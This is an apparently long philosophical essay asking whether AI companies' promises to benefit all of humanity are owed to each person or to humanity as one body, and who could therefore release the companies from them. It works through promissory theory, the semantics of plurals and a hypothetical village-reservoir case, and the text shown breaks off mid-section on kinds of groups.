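# Promises to benefit all of humanity: whether they are owed to each person or to humanity as one body, and who could waive them

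## What a promise is, who can release it, and two ways to speak of a group

Several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, have said publicly that they want their work to benefit all of humanity. Such statements resemble promises, and a person who has made a promise can normally ask whoever received it to release them. A man who has promised his neighbour a lift to the airport can ask to be let off if the day becomes awkward. If the neighbour says "never mind", he no longer has a duty to drive. Whom would an AI company have to ask to be released from its promise to benefit all of humanity?

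That depends on who holds the promise, and there are four possible answers. On the *distributive reading*, the company owes its promise to each person separately, so each person holds their own claim. On the *collective reading*, the company owes it to humanity as one body, which holds a single claim. On the *joint reading*, all people share one claim without forming a body. On the *purpose reading*, the company has a duty to pursue a public purpose but doesn't owe that duty to any particular promisee.

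People disagree about whether a mission statement morally binds its author. A company could say that it announced a hope or a business plan, not a promise. The question of release arises only if that reply fails, so we will assume for the sake of argument that it does.

### What the promisee holds

A promise creates a duty that its maker, the *promisor*, would not otherwise have. The promisor owes this duty to the *promisee*, the party who received the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts this duty with the duty not to harm, which each person owes equally to everyone.

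A promise gives the promisee a *claim*, a right that the promisor do the promised thing. Sreenivasan (2005), in *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights*, gives the standard definition: X has a claim against Y that Y do something if and only if Y is under a duty toward X to do it. Sreenivasan points out that the definition pairs every claim with a duty but gives no method for finding the two parties. The parties are obvious when someone promises a friend a lift to the airport, but when a promise is about humanity, the main difficulty is finding who holds the claim.

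According to Sreenivasan's summary of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, full control over another person's duty consists of three powers: to waive the duty, to decide whether to enforce it after a breach, and to waive the compensation that the breach made due. A promisee *releases* a promisor by using the first power. A released promisor who does nothing has broken no promise and owes neither an apology nor amends.

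In a tradition from Grotius and Kant to Hart, only the promisee has the power to release the promisor. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, compares the duty to a lock with one key, which the promisee keeps and may use unwisely. If the promise has become unfairly burdensome, the promisee may have good reason to release the promisor, but the duty stands until the promisee does so.

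Molina argues that either party can end some undertakings, which Molina calls "commitments". The person who receives a commitment may demand performance, may blame the other party for a breach, and alone has the right to forgive it, but the person who made the commitment can also end it by saying so. In the main example, sexual fidelity, Paula owes John fidelity for as long as their arrangement lasts, and she can end the arrangement by telling him, without his permission. An opponent would say that Paula's change of mind only gives John an overwhelming reason to release her. Molina rejects this because Paula takes herself to be ending the duty, not asking John to end it. If the AI companies' statements were commitments in this sense, a company could end its duty by announcing that it was doing so, without asking anyone. That model fits lovers better than a firm addressing the public, since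 much of the value of the firm's word to outsiders is that the firm can't take it back when keeping it gets expensive. But the statements could still be commitments, and treating them as promises sets that possibility aside.

Pruss (2015), in *Promises without release*, raises a challenge from the other direction. In the example, a manager promises to fire an employee if the employee is inexcusably late once more for a meeting with upper management, and the employee is late. If the employee could now say "I release you", the promise would have been pointless. So either the manager made no promise, or some promisees cannot release the promisor, and Pruss explores the second possibility. The example works because the promisee does not want what is promised, and many people would call it a threat. Promises to benefit someone are different, and the ordinary rule looks secure for them.

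Most theories of promising also require some response from the promisee, which philosophers call *uptake*. Stephen Darwall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likens a promise to a gift, because nobody can make a promise to a person who refuses it. Most people alive have never read an AI company's charter, let alone accepted anything in it, which is one of the better reasons to doubt that the companies have promised everyone anything. Hallie Liberto's work weakens this doubt a little. She argues that when promisees are absent or not yet specified at the time the promisor takes on the duty, their uptake can come later. Small children are a harder case. Nick Leonard thinks that promisors owe them fidelity even though they cannot rely on a promise in the usual way. Albrecht suggests that a parent who promises a child a good education can accept the promise on the child's behalf,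 but only because the parent is already responsible for the child. AI companies have no such responsibility for the world's small children.

A person can also hold a claim without being able to waive it. Someone in a coma still has a claim that others not steal from them, though they cannot waive any claim. A worker has a claim not to be put to work in unsafe conditions, and the law may deny them the power to waive it. Sreenivasan uses both cases against the *will theory*, which equates having a claim with having some control over another's duty. The rival *interest theory* easily accounts for both, because it ties the claim to whoever stands to benefit from the duty. So even if we knew everyone who held a claim under a promise to humanity, we would not yet know who could release the promisor.

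### Performance, lapse and justified breach

A promise can end without a release. The simplest way is for the promisor to do what was promised. Once the neighbour gets to the airport, the promisor owes nothing more. A promise to go on doing something, such as making a payment every year, never quite ends this way.

A promise can also *lapse*, meaning that the duty disappears although nobody has waived it. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, explain lapse by what they call the point of a promise. When Leo promises Karen his wooden model of HMS Beagle, he communicates a reason for giving it to her that concerns her, namely that she collects ship models. If Karen then loses all interest, sells her collection and says she wants the Beagle for kindling, Leo no longer has to hand it over. If a violinist has promised her neighbour not to play on Sundays, her duty weakens as he goes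 deaf and disappears once he hears nothing.

This gives promisors less freedom than it may seem to. Suppose Alice promises to meet Brandon at the pub at eight, and her secret motive is to befriend the bartender. If the bartender is off sick, she still has to turn up unless Brandon releases her, because she never communicated that motive to him. She would not have to turn up if a curfew began at one minute past eight, because then they could not have their drink. A promisor also cannot simply declare that the point of a promise has gone. Riedener and Schwind imagine Rose, a devout Christian, who promises Sam that she will help baptise his daughter for the good of the girl's soul. Rose then reads Feuerbach and loses her faith. If Sam could know all of Feuerbach's arguments and still reasonably believe that baptism does his daughter good, Rose still owes him her help. An AI company that had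 stopped believing in its mission would be in much the same position as Rose.

People have long disagreed about how much circumstances must change to end a duty to keep a promise. Sidgwick wrote in *Methods of Ethics* that probably everyone would agree the promisee ought to release the promisor when circumstances have altered the effects of keeping the promise. If the promisee refuses, some people would say the promisor is still bound, and others would say that a considerable change had removed the duty. Sidgwick thought the second view made the duty much less definite. He also saw a special difficulty with promisees who have died or whom the promisor cannot reach, because they cannot release the promisor even where keeping the promise would go against what both sides would have wanted. A promise to some eight billion people, many of whom no company could consult, shares some of this difficulty.

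In a *justified breach*, unlike a release or a lapse, the promise still binds, but the promisor is right to break it because something weightier requires it. In the standard case, from Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930), a man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and breaks the appointment to prevent a serious accident. He has done the right thing, but Ross thinks he will feel some compunction and has a duty to make it up to the friend somehow. Ross also thinks that doing more good justifies breaking a promise only if the difference is large. If keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, and another act would produce 1,001 units for B, who has been promised nothing, the extra unit does not justify breaking the promise.

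The consideration that outweighs a promise can be an ordinary one. *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (Owens 2016) describes a person who has promised a friend lunch and has a child waiting at school for a lift home. Neither the friend nor the child stands to lose much, but the adult must let one of them down. For Owens, breaking a binding promise always wrongs the promisee, even when the breach is fully justified, and a sign of this is that the promisee is then in a position to forgive. He allows that some considerations, such as a serious injury on the eve of a promised holiday, stop the promise from binding at all, so it is not always clear whether a promise has been justifiably broken or has lapsed.

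Still, the difference between being released from a promise and being justified in breaking it matters in practice. A company that says "the emergency required it" has offered a justification for breaking its promise, but it has not shown that anyone released it. Even if the justification is good, the promisees may still be owed amends.

### The children laughed, the children gathered

"Humanity" refers to a great many people, and a statement about many people can be *distributive* or *collective*. "The children laughed" is distributive because it means that each child laughed. "The children gathered in the garden" is collective because no single child can gather. Many predicates can be read either way. *Plurals* (Winter and Scha, 2014) gives the example "the girls weigh 50kg", which may describe the weight of each girl or of all of them together. Adding "each" or "together" makes clear which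 the speaker means.

The philosopher and linguist Godehard Link proposed that distributive sentences contain a silent counterpart of the word "each", the *distributivity operator*, which linguists write as D:

D(P)(X) means that P(x) holds for every x in X.

Here X is the group and P is what the speaker says of it. If X is the children and P is "laughed", then D(P)(X) means that every child laughed. Without D, P applies to the group directly, as P(X), which on Link's account gives the collective reading. For example, "The girls had a beer" means that each girl had her own beer if D is applied, and that they shared one if it isn't.

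Remko Scha had offered a competing account, on which no hidden operator is necessary. Laughing takes lungs, individuals have lungs and collections do not, and so anyone who knows what "laugh" means will understand "the children laughed" as a statement about individual children. De Vries (2017), in *Two kinds of distributivity*, argues that a full theory needs both accounts. Part of her evidence is this pair of sentences:

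- The children are hiding somewhere.
- The class is hiding somewhere.

The sentence about the children has two readings. It can mean that all the children are hiding in one place, or that each child is hiding in some place, perhaps one behind the shed and another up a tree. The sentence about the class has only the first reading, although the class consists of exactly the same children. According to De Vries, this is because the silent "each" needs members to range over. "The children" supplies them, but "the class" is a group noun, which names a single thing, as "the tree" does, so the grammar of the sentence has no access to the members.

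De Vries accepts that sentences with group nouns can imply things about individuals. "The committee laughed" plainly means that its members laughed. She explains this by Scha's mechanism, in which the inference comes from what we know about laughing. Even a thoroughly collective verb has some implications for individuals. If the children gathered in the garden, for example, each child was in the garden. The linguist David Dowty drew attention to this kind of inference.

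"Humanity" is a singular noun and seems to belong with "the class" rather than with "the children". This gives the collective reading some grammatical support, though not much. Benefiting is a lot like laughing, since whatever benefits a population usually does so by benefiting people in it. And a singular noun can name something that is unable to make decisions, as "the class" does when a school class has no way of making up its mind. A company or a state does have a way, which makes it a *group agent*, a group with a procedure for forming decisions that count as its own. We can't tell from the noun "humanity" whether humanity is a group agent.

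### What the word "all" adds

Link's formula uses "every", but everyday plurals are looser. People can truthfully say "the girls are linguists" when a few of the girls have other jobs, especially, as De Vries notes, if the group is large. They couldn't truthfully say "all the girls are linguists" in that case.

The explanation starts from an oddity in how plurals are negated. In an example from *Homogeneity effects in natural language semantics* (Križ 2019), "Mr. Benfleet published the books" means that he published pretty much all of them, while "Mr. Benfleet didn't publish the books" means that he published pretty much none. If he published half, neither sentence is true. *Neither True nor False* (2026) states the general pattern for a plural such as "the X" and a distributive predicate P. "The X are P" is true if every member of X is P and false if no member is, with a gap in between where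 it is neither.

Listeners can be lenient in that gap. If 98 of 100 girls are linguists and the other two don't matter for the purpose at hand, most people will accept "the girls are linguists", much as they accept "it's three o'clock" at two minutes past. Adding "all" closes the gap, because "all the girls are linguists" is false if even one girl is not. The odd negation and the tolerance of exceptions occur together, and "all" removes both. *Interpreting plural predication* treats this as evidence that they have a common source. Linguists disagree about the mechanism. Some build the looseness into the silent operator, and *Distributive kind predication* treats that operator as weaker than the spoken word "each". On that view, Link's formula is a slight idealisation.

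A firm that promises "to pay the residents" might say it had more or less kept its word if two cheques out of a hundred went astray, but it could not say so if it had promised "to pay all the residents". So the "all" in the AI companies' phrase makes it harder for them to leave a few people out. It does not settle whether the phrase should be read distributively, as about each person, or collectively, as about the group. Winter and Scha point out that "all of the girls met" still requires a collection of girls, because one girl cannot meet by herself.

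### Who gains, and to whom the promise is owed

The last few paragraphs concern what the company promised, and so who must gain if it is to keep its word. Whoever gains is a *beneficiary*, but the promisee is whoever the promise was made to, and the two can be different. The sentence "we will benefit all of humanity" identifies the beneficiaries but not the promisee, which might be humanity, the company's donors or employees, or a government that granted the company something in return.

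Ross complained that some moral theories treat our neighbours only as "possible beneficiaries" of what we do, when a neighbour may also be someone to whom we have made a promise. In Sreenivasan's example, you promise your brother that you will pay your sister £100. Your sister gets the money, but you made the promise to your brother, and ordinarily he is the one who can release you from it.

The number of promisees and the number of beneficiaries can vary independently:

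| | One person gains | Each of many people gains |
|---|---|---|
| The promisor owes it to one promisee | A woman promises her brother that she will pay their sister £100. | A firm promises a charity that it will feed each child in a school. |
| The promisor owes it to each of many promisees | A man promises each of his three sisters that he will look after their mother. | A bank promises each saver that it will return that saver's own deposit. |

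The firm and the bank both have something to do for each of many people, but their promises differ in where "every" falls. For every saver, the bank owes that saver the return of their deposit. The firm owes it to the charity that every child gets a meal. So the bank has as many promisees as it has savers, while the firm has only one, just as the hidden children may have many hiding places while the hidden class has one. If the firm wants to be released from its promise, the natural party to ask is the charity, even though the children will go hungry.

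Some philosophers would object that the children should have a say as well. On the interest theory, a promisor owes a duty to the person it is meant to benefit, so the sister in Sreenivasan's example would hold a claim alongside her brother. Hart thought this was wrong. The theory also risks giving claims to too many people, because if the sister means to spend the £100 on her own child, the child benefits too, and hardly anyone wants to give the child a claim. Matthew Kramer, who defends the interest theory, tries to limit who has a claim with a test. A person holds a claim if showing that they suffered a loss is enough to establish that the promisor broke the promise. The sister passes because it is enough to show that she never got her £100, but her child fails because a missing present doesn't establish that the promise was broken. Sreenivasan asks how the brother, who loses no money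 either way, is supposed to pass this test.

Contract law has met the same problem. Williston held in *The Law Of Contracts* that where a contract gives an outside beneficiary a direct right, the original parties ought not to extinguish it without the beneficiary's consent. That leaves open whether the right arises when the parties make the promise, when the beneficiary hears of it, or when the beneficiary assents. So a beneficiary may sometimes hold a claim, but showing that they do requires more than showing that they stand to gain.

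### The village and the reservoir

A small case makes the four readings easier to compare. A firm runs a reservoir above a village of 100 people. It promises the village that it will keep the reservoir safe and pay each resident $10 a year. Some years later, the firm asks the villagers to release it from the whole promise. They hold a vote, and 60 choose to release the firm while 40 do not.

The money the firm promised is a *divisible performance*, which means the firm can give it to one person and withhold it from another. It could keep paying the 40 and stop paying the 60, which would cut its bill from $1,000 a year to $400. Safety is indivisible, because the firm cannot maintain the dam for the 40 without also maintaining it for the 60. An AI company's promise could include both kinds of performance. A share of the profits would be divisible, like the $10, and protection from a global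 catastrophe would be indivisible, like the dam.

The wording doesn't settle who the promisee is. "Each resident" specifies who gets the money, but "the village" might refer to 100 individual people or to a single body. The promise also leaves the effect of a vote open, because it contains no *decision rule* to determine whose agreement counts as the group's agreement. Sixty votes would be enough under a simple majority rule, but not under a two-thirds rule, which needs 67, or a unanimity rule.

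Suppose, finally, that nothing else has changed. The reservoir is still full, the same 100 people still live beneath it, and the firm can afford both the repairs and the payments. The firm then cannot claim that the promise has lapsed or that an emergency justifies breaking it, so it can appeal only to the vote.

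## The view that the promise is owed to each person

On the distributive reading, the votes of 60 villagers alone cannot release the reservoir firm from anything it owes the other 40, because each villager holds a separate claim that nobody else can give up. Likewise, if an AI company owed its promise to each person alive, a majority could not release it from what it owed the rest.

### Why each person would hold a claim

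If a dam bursts and drowns the residents of a village, the village suffers no separate harm beyond the harm to them. Humanity is much the same. A new medicine benefits humanity by curing people, and a global catastrophe harms humanity by killing people or ruining their lives. So a company that promises to benefit all of humanity has promised something about individual lives, and if it leaves some people out, those people bear the loss.

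This doesn't show that the company owes those people anything, since a person can gain from a promise without being its promisee, like the sister who gets the £100. The distributive reading also needs the premise that the company made its promise to the same people it said it would benefit. The best evidence for this would be that it addressed them directly. When a shop puts up a sign offering a refund to every dissatisfied customer, the customers are the promisees, and each can ask for their own money back. An AI company that publishes a statement telling the whole world that it will benefit everyone looks rather like the shop, although it may really have been addressing its investors and staff.

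Forgiveness is another reason to think that each person has a claim. Molina holds that only someone who is owed an action has the right to forgive the failure to do it. Suppose a company shares its gains with everyone except the people of one poor country. Those people could demand their share and blame the company for withholding it. A satisfied customer in a rich country could not forgive the company on their behalf, which would be odd if the excluded people had no claims of their own.

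Lawyers do not always start from this presumption. In California, a right that a contract gives several people is presumed to be joint unless express words show otherwise, according to a state supreme court ruling on a promissory note, published by SCOCAL. The words "each person" would meet that test, but "all of humanity" may not. However, courts need some default rule to decide who can collect on an ambiguous note, so the rule is weak evidence about what a company morally owes the public.

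### Why nobody else can release the promisor

If each person does hold a claim, the next step in the argument is that only that person can waive it. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classed promissory rights as "special rights", which belong only to the parties to a particular transaction. In an example from Owens, quoted by Molina, a passenger whom a driver has promised a lift home can insist on it for any reason, good or bad. A villager who spitefully refuses to release the firm may be behaving badly, but the firm still has its duty to that villager.

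Consent to enter land works similarly. Sakharova (2024) explains in *(Mis)Understanding Correlativity in Contractual Relations* that a landowner who permits a visitor to enter removes the visitor's duty to keep out, whether or not the visitor knows it. The permission covers only that owner's land. If 60 of the 100 landowners in a valley invite walkers in, the walkers must still stay off the other 40 properties.

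Sakharova herself thinks that contracts work differently. In English law, a promisee can't end the promisor's contractual duty just by announcing a release, because a binding release needs a deed or something given in return. She objects to the idea that the promisee alone decides whether the promisor must perform. Legal systems differ on whether the debtor has to take part in a release, and Max-EuP 2012, an encyclopedia of European private law, calls the question far from clear. Sakharova discusses only contracts, not moral promises. If her argument applied to moral promises too, release would be harder, because the promisor would have to take part as well as the promisee, but the promisee's neighbours would gain no new power to grant it.

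Molina's "commitments" raise a different doubt. A company that had only made a commitment could free itself by announcing a change of mind, but not by changing its mind privately. Third parties still could not free it. The reservoir firm could end its duties to the 40 by telling them, and the votes of the 60 would make no difference.

Molina's explanation of why people can cancel some of their own duties also counts against treating a promise of safety as a commitment. Fidelity between lovers is valuable partly because both remain free to stop, whereas a duty not to injure people would be pointless if the person under it could cancel it just by saying so. Keeping a reservoir from bursting is much more like not injuring people than like fidelity. Molina also allows that there may be voluntary duties that neither side can end, possibly including some that a person takes on with a new citizenship.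 If a promise to humanity were like that, it would still bind even if everyone agreed to release the promisor. But a promise to do people good is not obviously a duty of this kind, since people can usually decline a benefit.

### Sixty releases out of a hundred

The firm promised each villager two things, $10 a year and a safe reservoir, so the 100 villagers hold 200 claims in total. The 60 who voted to release the firm gave up their 120 claims. The other 40 still hold all 80 of theirs.

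Each villager who releases the firm reduces the money it owes by $10 a year. If *r* villagers release it, it owes 10 × (100 − *r*) dollars a year, or $400 when *r* is 60. The law has a similar rule for partial creditors. Each can claim only their own share of a debt, and the shares are equal unless the contract or the law provides otherwise, according to Trans-Lex, an online collection of rules of commercial law.

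Safety can't be divided in this way. Each of the 40 has a claim to the same thing, a dam that holds, and the firm can't give them 40 per cent of one. It therefore keeps its full duty to maintain the dam until *r* reaches 100, when everyone has released it.

So the 60 villagers lose their $10, the 40 keep theirs, and the firm must still keep the reservoir safe. The 60 will be as safe as before, but only because they benefit from a promise now owed to the 40. If the firm neglected the dam and it burst, the firm would have broken its word to the 40 alone. The 60 could still complain that it had flooded their houses, because the duty not to harm people doesn't depend on a promise. They might have done better with separate ballots on the money and the reservoir, since a villager who doesn't need $10 could then give up the money and keep the claim to safety.

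Some of the benefits that an AI company might promise are harder to withhold from particular people than money is, but easier to withhold than the benefits of a dam. A company can keep a product out of one country, for instance, but it can't keep out all of the product's effects on jobs or prices.

A promisor who asks for release also can't treat silence as a yes. In de Kenessey's *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation*, someone promises a partner, Dee Dee, to wash the dishes. If Dee Dee says "don't worry about doing the dishes", the promisor is released without having to reply. But if the promisor asks to leave the dishes until tomorrow, Dee Dee has to say yes. De Kenessey explains the difference by each side's bias. The promisor bears the burden of performing and is likely to be too eager to get out of it. By this standard, everyone who ignored an AI company's request for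 release would count as a holdout.

### Unanimity among 8.3 billion people

Unanimity is a strict rule, but a village can sometimes meet it. If each of 100 villagers independently has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

Now take 8.3 billion people, and let each one agree with a probability of one minus one in a billion, again independently. This is far closer to full agreement than any real poll on any subject is likely to come. The chance that nobody refuses is

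(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,300,000,000 ≈ e^(−8.3) ≈ 0.00025,

or about 1 in 4,000. On average, 8.3 people would refuse. For an even chance of unanimity, the probability that a given person refuses would have to be about 1 in 12 billion. If it were one in a million, there would be 8,300 refusals on average, and the chance of none at all would be less than 1 in 10^3,600.

People do not decide independently. They copy their friends and follow religious and political leaders, which could make unanimity more likely than the formula implies. If everyone on Earth did whatever one person did, the chance of unanimous agreement would be the chance that this person agreed. But no such person exists, and a campaign for release would give some people a new reason to refuse.

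Bargaining makes it even harder to get everyone's agreement. Suppose the reservoir firm would save $50,000 by abandoning the dam, and 99 villagers have agreed to let it. The last villager could ask for nearly the whole $50,000. Every villager can see this, so each has a reason to wait and be the last to sign.

### Information, freedom and competence

Not every yes is a valid release from a promise. A release changes what one person owes another, as a promise does, so it seems reasonable to apply the same tests to both. In *On Promises*, Grotius requires that a promisor have the use of reason, and asks how far a promise binds if it was made in error or out of fear. Medical ethics similarly requires that a patient who consents to treatment know what it involves, be free to refuse and be competent to decide. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, called the research subject's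 voluntary consent "absolutely essential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*.

De Kenessey borrows an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Diego offers Cora a Van Gogh for $1,000, and she promises to fetch the money. Diego knows that the painting is a forgery, so her promise does not bind her. On de Kenessey's account, a promise brings about a joint decision, which requires both sides to deliberate in good faith. Diego hid the fact that Cora's reason for paying was false, so they never made a joint decision. De Kenessey treats a release as the retraction of a joint decision, so a release obtained by similar deception should not free the promisor. If the reservoir firm knows of a crack in the dam but assures the 60 villagers that the dam needs no maintenance, it still owes each of them its duty to keep them safe, even if they all agree to release it.

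Uncertainty need not invalidate a release if it is disclosed honestly. A villager who hears that the engineers disagree about the dam can still decide to take the risk. Similarly, an AI company could get a valid release without being able to predict what its systems will do, provided that it told people what it knew, including any worrying test results.

In Thomson's example about freedom, Bert holds a gun to Anna's head until she promises to bring him $1,000. If a firm threatened to cut off the water of anyone who voted no, the releases it got would be about as valid as Anna's promise. Paying for releases seems acceptable, because a villager who turns down $200 is no worse off than before. Payment is more doubtful if a villager is so poor that refusing $200 is unthinkable, and people disagree about whether such desperation makes a choice invalid. Some people also live under governments that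 would punish them for giving the wrong answer to a worldwide poll, so their answers could hardly count as free.

Infants, people in a coma and people with advanced dementia can't release anyone from the promise. Roughly 130 million people alive today are less than a year old, so unanimous release would be impossible even if every competent adult agreed. Leaving infants out of the count by adopting the will theory, which ties claims to control, would mean that a company that promised to benefit all of humanity owed nothing to newborn babies, who are presumably part of humanity. It is better to say that the promisee's power is exclusive in the sense that nobody else owns it, and that a person can own a power they are not yet able to use.

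Guardians might be able to waive a promise on a child's behalf. Parents already make decisions for their children about money and surgery, and Albrecht allows a parent to accept a promise for a child. But parents have this authority for the child's sake. A mother in the village could reasonably give up her son's $10 a year in return for a school place worth more to him, but not as a favour to the firm. By the same logic, guardians could release an AI company from a promise to their children if the company offered the children something clearly better, but they could not waive a baby's protection from catastrophe so that other people could have cheaper electricity.

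On a stricter view, guardians may only preserve a child's claim until the child is old enough to decide whether to waive it. By then other children will have been born, so there will never be a time when everyone alive can release the company from its promise. Allowing guardians to waive the claim wouldn't help the company much, because it would still need consent from the guardians of every child on Earth.

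### One person's veto

This view seems to give every living person a veto. One villager can make the firm maintain a dam that the other 99 would happily do without, and one person in 8.3 billion could block something that everybody else wants. Railways and power grids are not run this way. The rule that nothing happens without consent comes from medicine, which typically involves one patient at a time, and Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medical and technological practice. A patient who refuses an operation also bears most of the consequences, whereas the consequences of one person's refusal to release an AI company from its promise may fall on everyone else.

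A New York court upheld a veto of this kind in 1962, in a case summarised in Lexplug's *Rick v. West*. In 1947 a developer, Chester Rick, had restricted a 62-acre tract to single-family houses, and a buyer relied on the restriction when she bought a half-acre lot. Later owners agreed to sell 15 acres of the tract for a community hospital, but she refused to release them from the restriction. They asked the court to allow the sale and compensate her with money instead. The court declined and would not weigh the public good of a hospital against her right.

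A defender of individual claims can reply that a veto covers only what the promisor promised. The homeowner could keep the hospital off Rick's tract, but she couldn't stop it from being built a few miles away. Likewise, a person who refuses to release an AI company from its promise doesn't stop it from building and selling its systems if it can do so while keeping the promise. This reply works well for narrow promises, but a promise to benefit everyone is about as broad as a promise can be, and a company might find that many of its plans conflict with it.

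Another reply is that the promisor chose the words. Rick's restrictions even contained an exception for "special unforeseen conditions", which the court read narrowly because a broad reading would have let the seller repeal the restrictions at will. An AI company could have promised to benefit most people, or reserved the right to end its promise after a two-thirds vote, so it is in a poor position to complain about being held to the word "all". But neither the people who would have used the hospital nor the billions who might suffer from an AI company's careless wording chose the words.

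A better answer is that breaking the promise can sometimes be justified. Just as the man in Ross's example could miss his appointment to prevent an accident, a company could break its promise to a holdout if enough were at stake, and then try to make amends. The owners in *Rick v. West* similarly wanted to build the hospital and compensate the homeowner, but the court gave her more protection than most moral views would give a promisee.

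A promise to one person can be outweighed when keeping it would leave billions of others much worse off. Suppose that everyone except one man has validly released a company from its promise, and that keeping it to him would mean withholding a treatment that would save millions of lives. If the company breaks the promise, he loses $10 a year. The difference in the good at stake is easily large enough to meet Ross's standard for breaking a promise, so the company should provide the treatment and pay the man his $10.

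The answer is less clear if the benefits are large only in total. Suppose the holdout would lose her protection from a fatal accident, while each of the other 8.3 billion people would gain a dollar. Someone who adds up benefits will weigh $8.3 billion against one woman's risk of death, and may well think the breach justified. Someone who compares people one at a time will say that nobody's dollar is worth as much as her life, however many people get one. Philosophers have not settled which is right. If the accident would be a global catastrophe, though, the others are in danger too. They have given up their right to complain of a broken promise, but their deaths would still count heavily against going ahead.

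So in the cases where the veto would be most outrageous, a breach is probably justified and the holdout can't stop the company. An objector might still find it strange that a company could honestly inform 8.3 billion people, win over all but one, and yet wrong that one by going ahead. The defender should accept this implication. The holdout has lost something the company owed them, and the company could easily give them an explanation and some compensation.

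A real company would be in a much worse position than this. It would owe amends to everyone who refused, everyone who never answered and every child whose guardian had no authority to agree, which could easily be hundreds of millions of people. It would also normally decide for itself whether the stakes were high enough to justify breaking its promise, and it would have a strong interest in deciding that they were. Each person owed amends could demand its reasons and dispute them.

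## The view that it is owed to humanity as one body

If an AI company owes its promise to humanity as one body, it needs humanity's collective consent to be released from the promise, rather than the consent of each of 8.3 billion people. No individual could block the release, just as no single professor can stop a university from cancelling a contract. But it is not obvious that humanity can give consent as one body.

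### One claim that outlives its members

People often make promises to organisations. In an example from *Group Agents and Moral Status* (Lovett and Riedener 2021), you promise the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme by October, but by late September you have done nothing. The vice chancellor rings to say that you have wronged the university, and this seems right.

Lovett and Riedener give three reasons to doubt that you really made the promise to the people who work at Oxford. Staff come and go, yet you still owe Oxford the programme after everyone who dealt with you has left. The staff who accepted your promise did so on the university's behalf, so they may never have gained claims of their own. And if you break the promise, you have to compensate the university itself rather than its members privately.

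Like a staff, humanity turns over, and almost everyone alive today will be dead in 120 years. If an AI company had made its promise only to them, its duty would end when they died, even though its statement seems to be about humanity's future. A claim held by humanity would pass to later generations without anyone having to renew it.

Some goods also seem to belong to humankind more than to anyone in it. Suppose a technology left everyone now alive in perfect health but unable to have children. Nobody would die early, but in little more than a century there would be no people. Many individuals would lose something, such as the children they had hoped for, but a list of their losses seems to leave out the biggest one, the end of humanity. Humanity's survival and its safe transition to a world with very powerful AI look like goods of this kind. This is a reason to doubt that humanity can be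 harmed only by harming particular people.

This is an argument about what the company promised, though, and the promisee could still be someone else.

The collective reading also avoids giving each of billions of people a veto over waiving the promise. That is convenient, but it is weak evidence about whom a company was addressing, and a single claim helps only if its holder can act on it.

### What people owe to an organisation, and why

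Organisations seem to have some claims but not others. Goldman Sachs has no right to vote, and a court that breaks up Standard Oil does not violate a right to life. Lovett and Riedener think simple theories can't explain this. If being a rational agent were enough to have every kind of claim, Goldman Sachs would have a right to vote. If claims required a life that can go well or badly, companies would have none, because companies aren't conscious.

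Their own explanation, the *Group Interest View*, starts from people's interest in taking part in successful group action. For example, running a good restaurant with your friends is better than running a restaurant and also having some friends. A group can't act successfully if it can't rely on what others have promised it, so breaking your promise to Oxford sets back the interests of everyone who willingly takes part in running it. Strictly speaking, Oxford's members have a claim on you and Oxford itself does not, but you should behave as if it did.

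Even if each member has a claim, as the Group Interest View holds, each probably does not have a veto over giving it up. The members have an interest in the university's acting successfully, and the university is acting when it decides that it no longer wants the programme. A promisor who then sought every lecturer's permission would be obstructing the university. The view can therefore leave the power of release with the organisation, even though it traces the claim back to people.

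The view may not extend to humanity. People do seem to care about humanity's achievements, and many would be glad to have played a small part in wiping out a disease, but Lovett and Riedener tie the interest to group agents. They discuss anime fans as a group that may not be an agent. Fans can celebrate a film together, and a fan may feel something like gratitude to the fandom. But nobody can make the fandom a promise, because accepting a promise requires the ability to understand that someone is making it and to rely on it in later deliberation. Humanity is more like the fandom than like Oxford, since it has never collectively taken note of an AI company's charter and planned around it.

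The Group Interest View also depends on the interest theory of claims, which Lovett and Riedener acknowledge has problems. They suggest that if the interest theory fails, a similar view could rest on people's autonomy. That would add little support for the view that the promise is owed to humanity as one body, since people would still exercise that autonomy by playing a part in a group agent.

### How a group says yes

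The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have given the best-known account of what makes a group an agent. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, summarise it as saying that an agent has states that work as its desires, its beliefs about its surroundings, and the decisions that those desires and beliefs together produce. A group can have all three without having a mind in the ordinary sense.

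The group needs a decision procedure of its own. The procedure turns the members' views, or the group's earlier decisions, into new decisions by a method that differs from how any one member would decide alone. It then gives members roles that together are enough to carry out the decision. Majority voting can do this, and so can a rule that one person gives the orders.

A group also needs somebody to speak for it. Collins and Lawford-Smith describe two steps by which a group makes a promise. The group first decides, through its procedure, that it will commit itself and that a certain office-holder will announce this. The office-holder then announces it, partly because of that decision and without breaking the other rules of the office. Release should work the same way, because it too changes what someone owes through an announcement. If the university's governing body votes to drop the graduate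 programme and the vice chancellor writes to tell you, you are released from your promise. You are not released if a porter tells you not to bother, or if the vice chancellor breaks the university's rules to let you off as a friend.

The village below the reservoir could meet these conditions if it had a council with the power to make and end contracts. The firm's promise to "the village" would then create one claim, and the council would decide what to do with it under its constitution. If a majority of councillors can end a contract, five of the nine could release the firm, whatever the 100 residents think. If the constitution refers such questions to the residents, the 60 votes would end the whole promise under a simple majority rule but leave it fully in force under a two-thirds rule.

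Once the village has released the firm, the 40 lose both the $10 and the promised safety that they would have kept on the distributive reading. They could complain that the village had treated them unfairly, but not that the firm had broken its promise. If the village had no council or other agreed way of deciding, the poll would show what 100 people wanted but would not be a decision by the village.

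### Humankind as a combination

Stephanie Collins sorts groups into three kinds in her *Precis of Group Duties*. A *collective*, such as a university, consists of agents united under a group-level decision procedure that can take moral considerations into account. A *coalition*, such as liberals, has no such procedure, but its members are commonly known to share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it. Any other collection of agents is a *combination*, and Collins gives humankind as an example.

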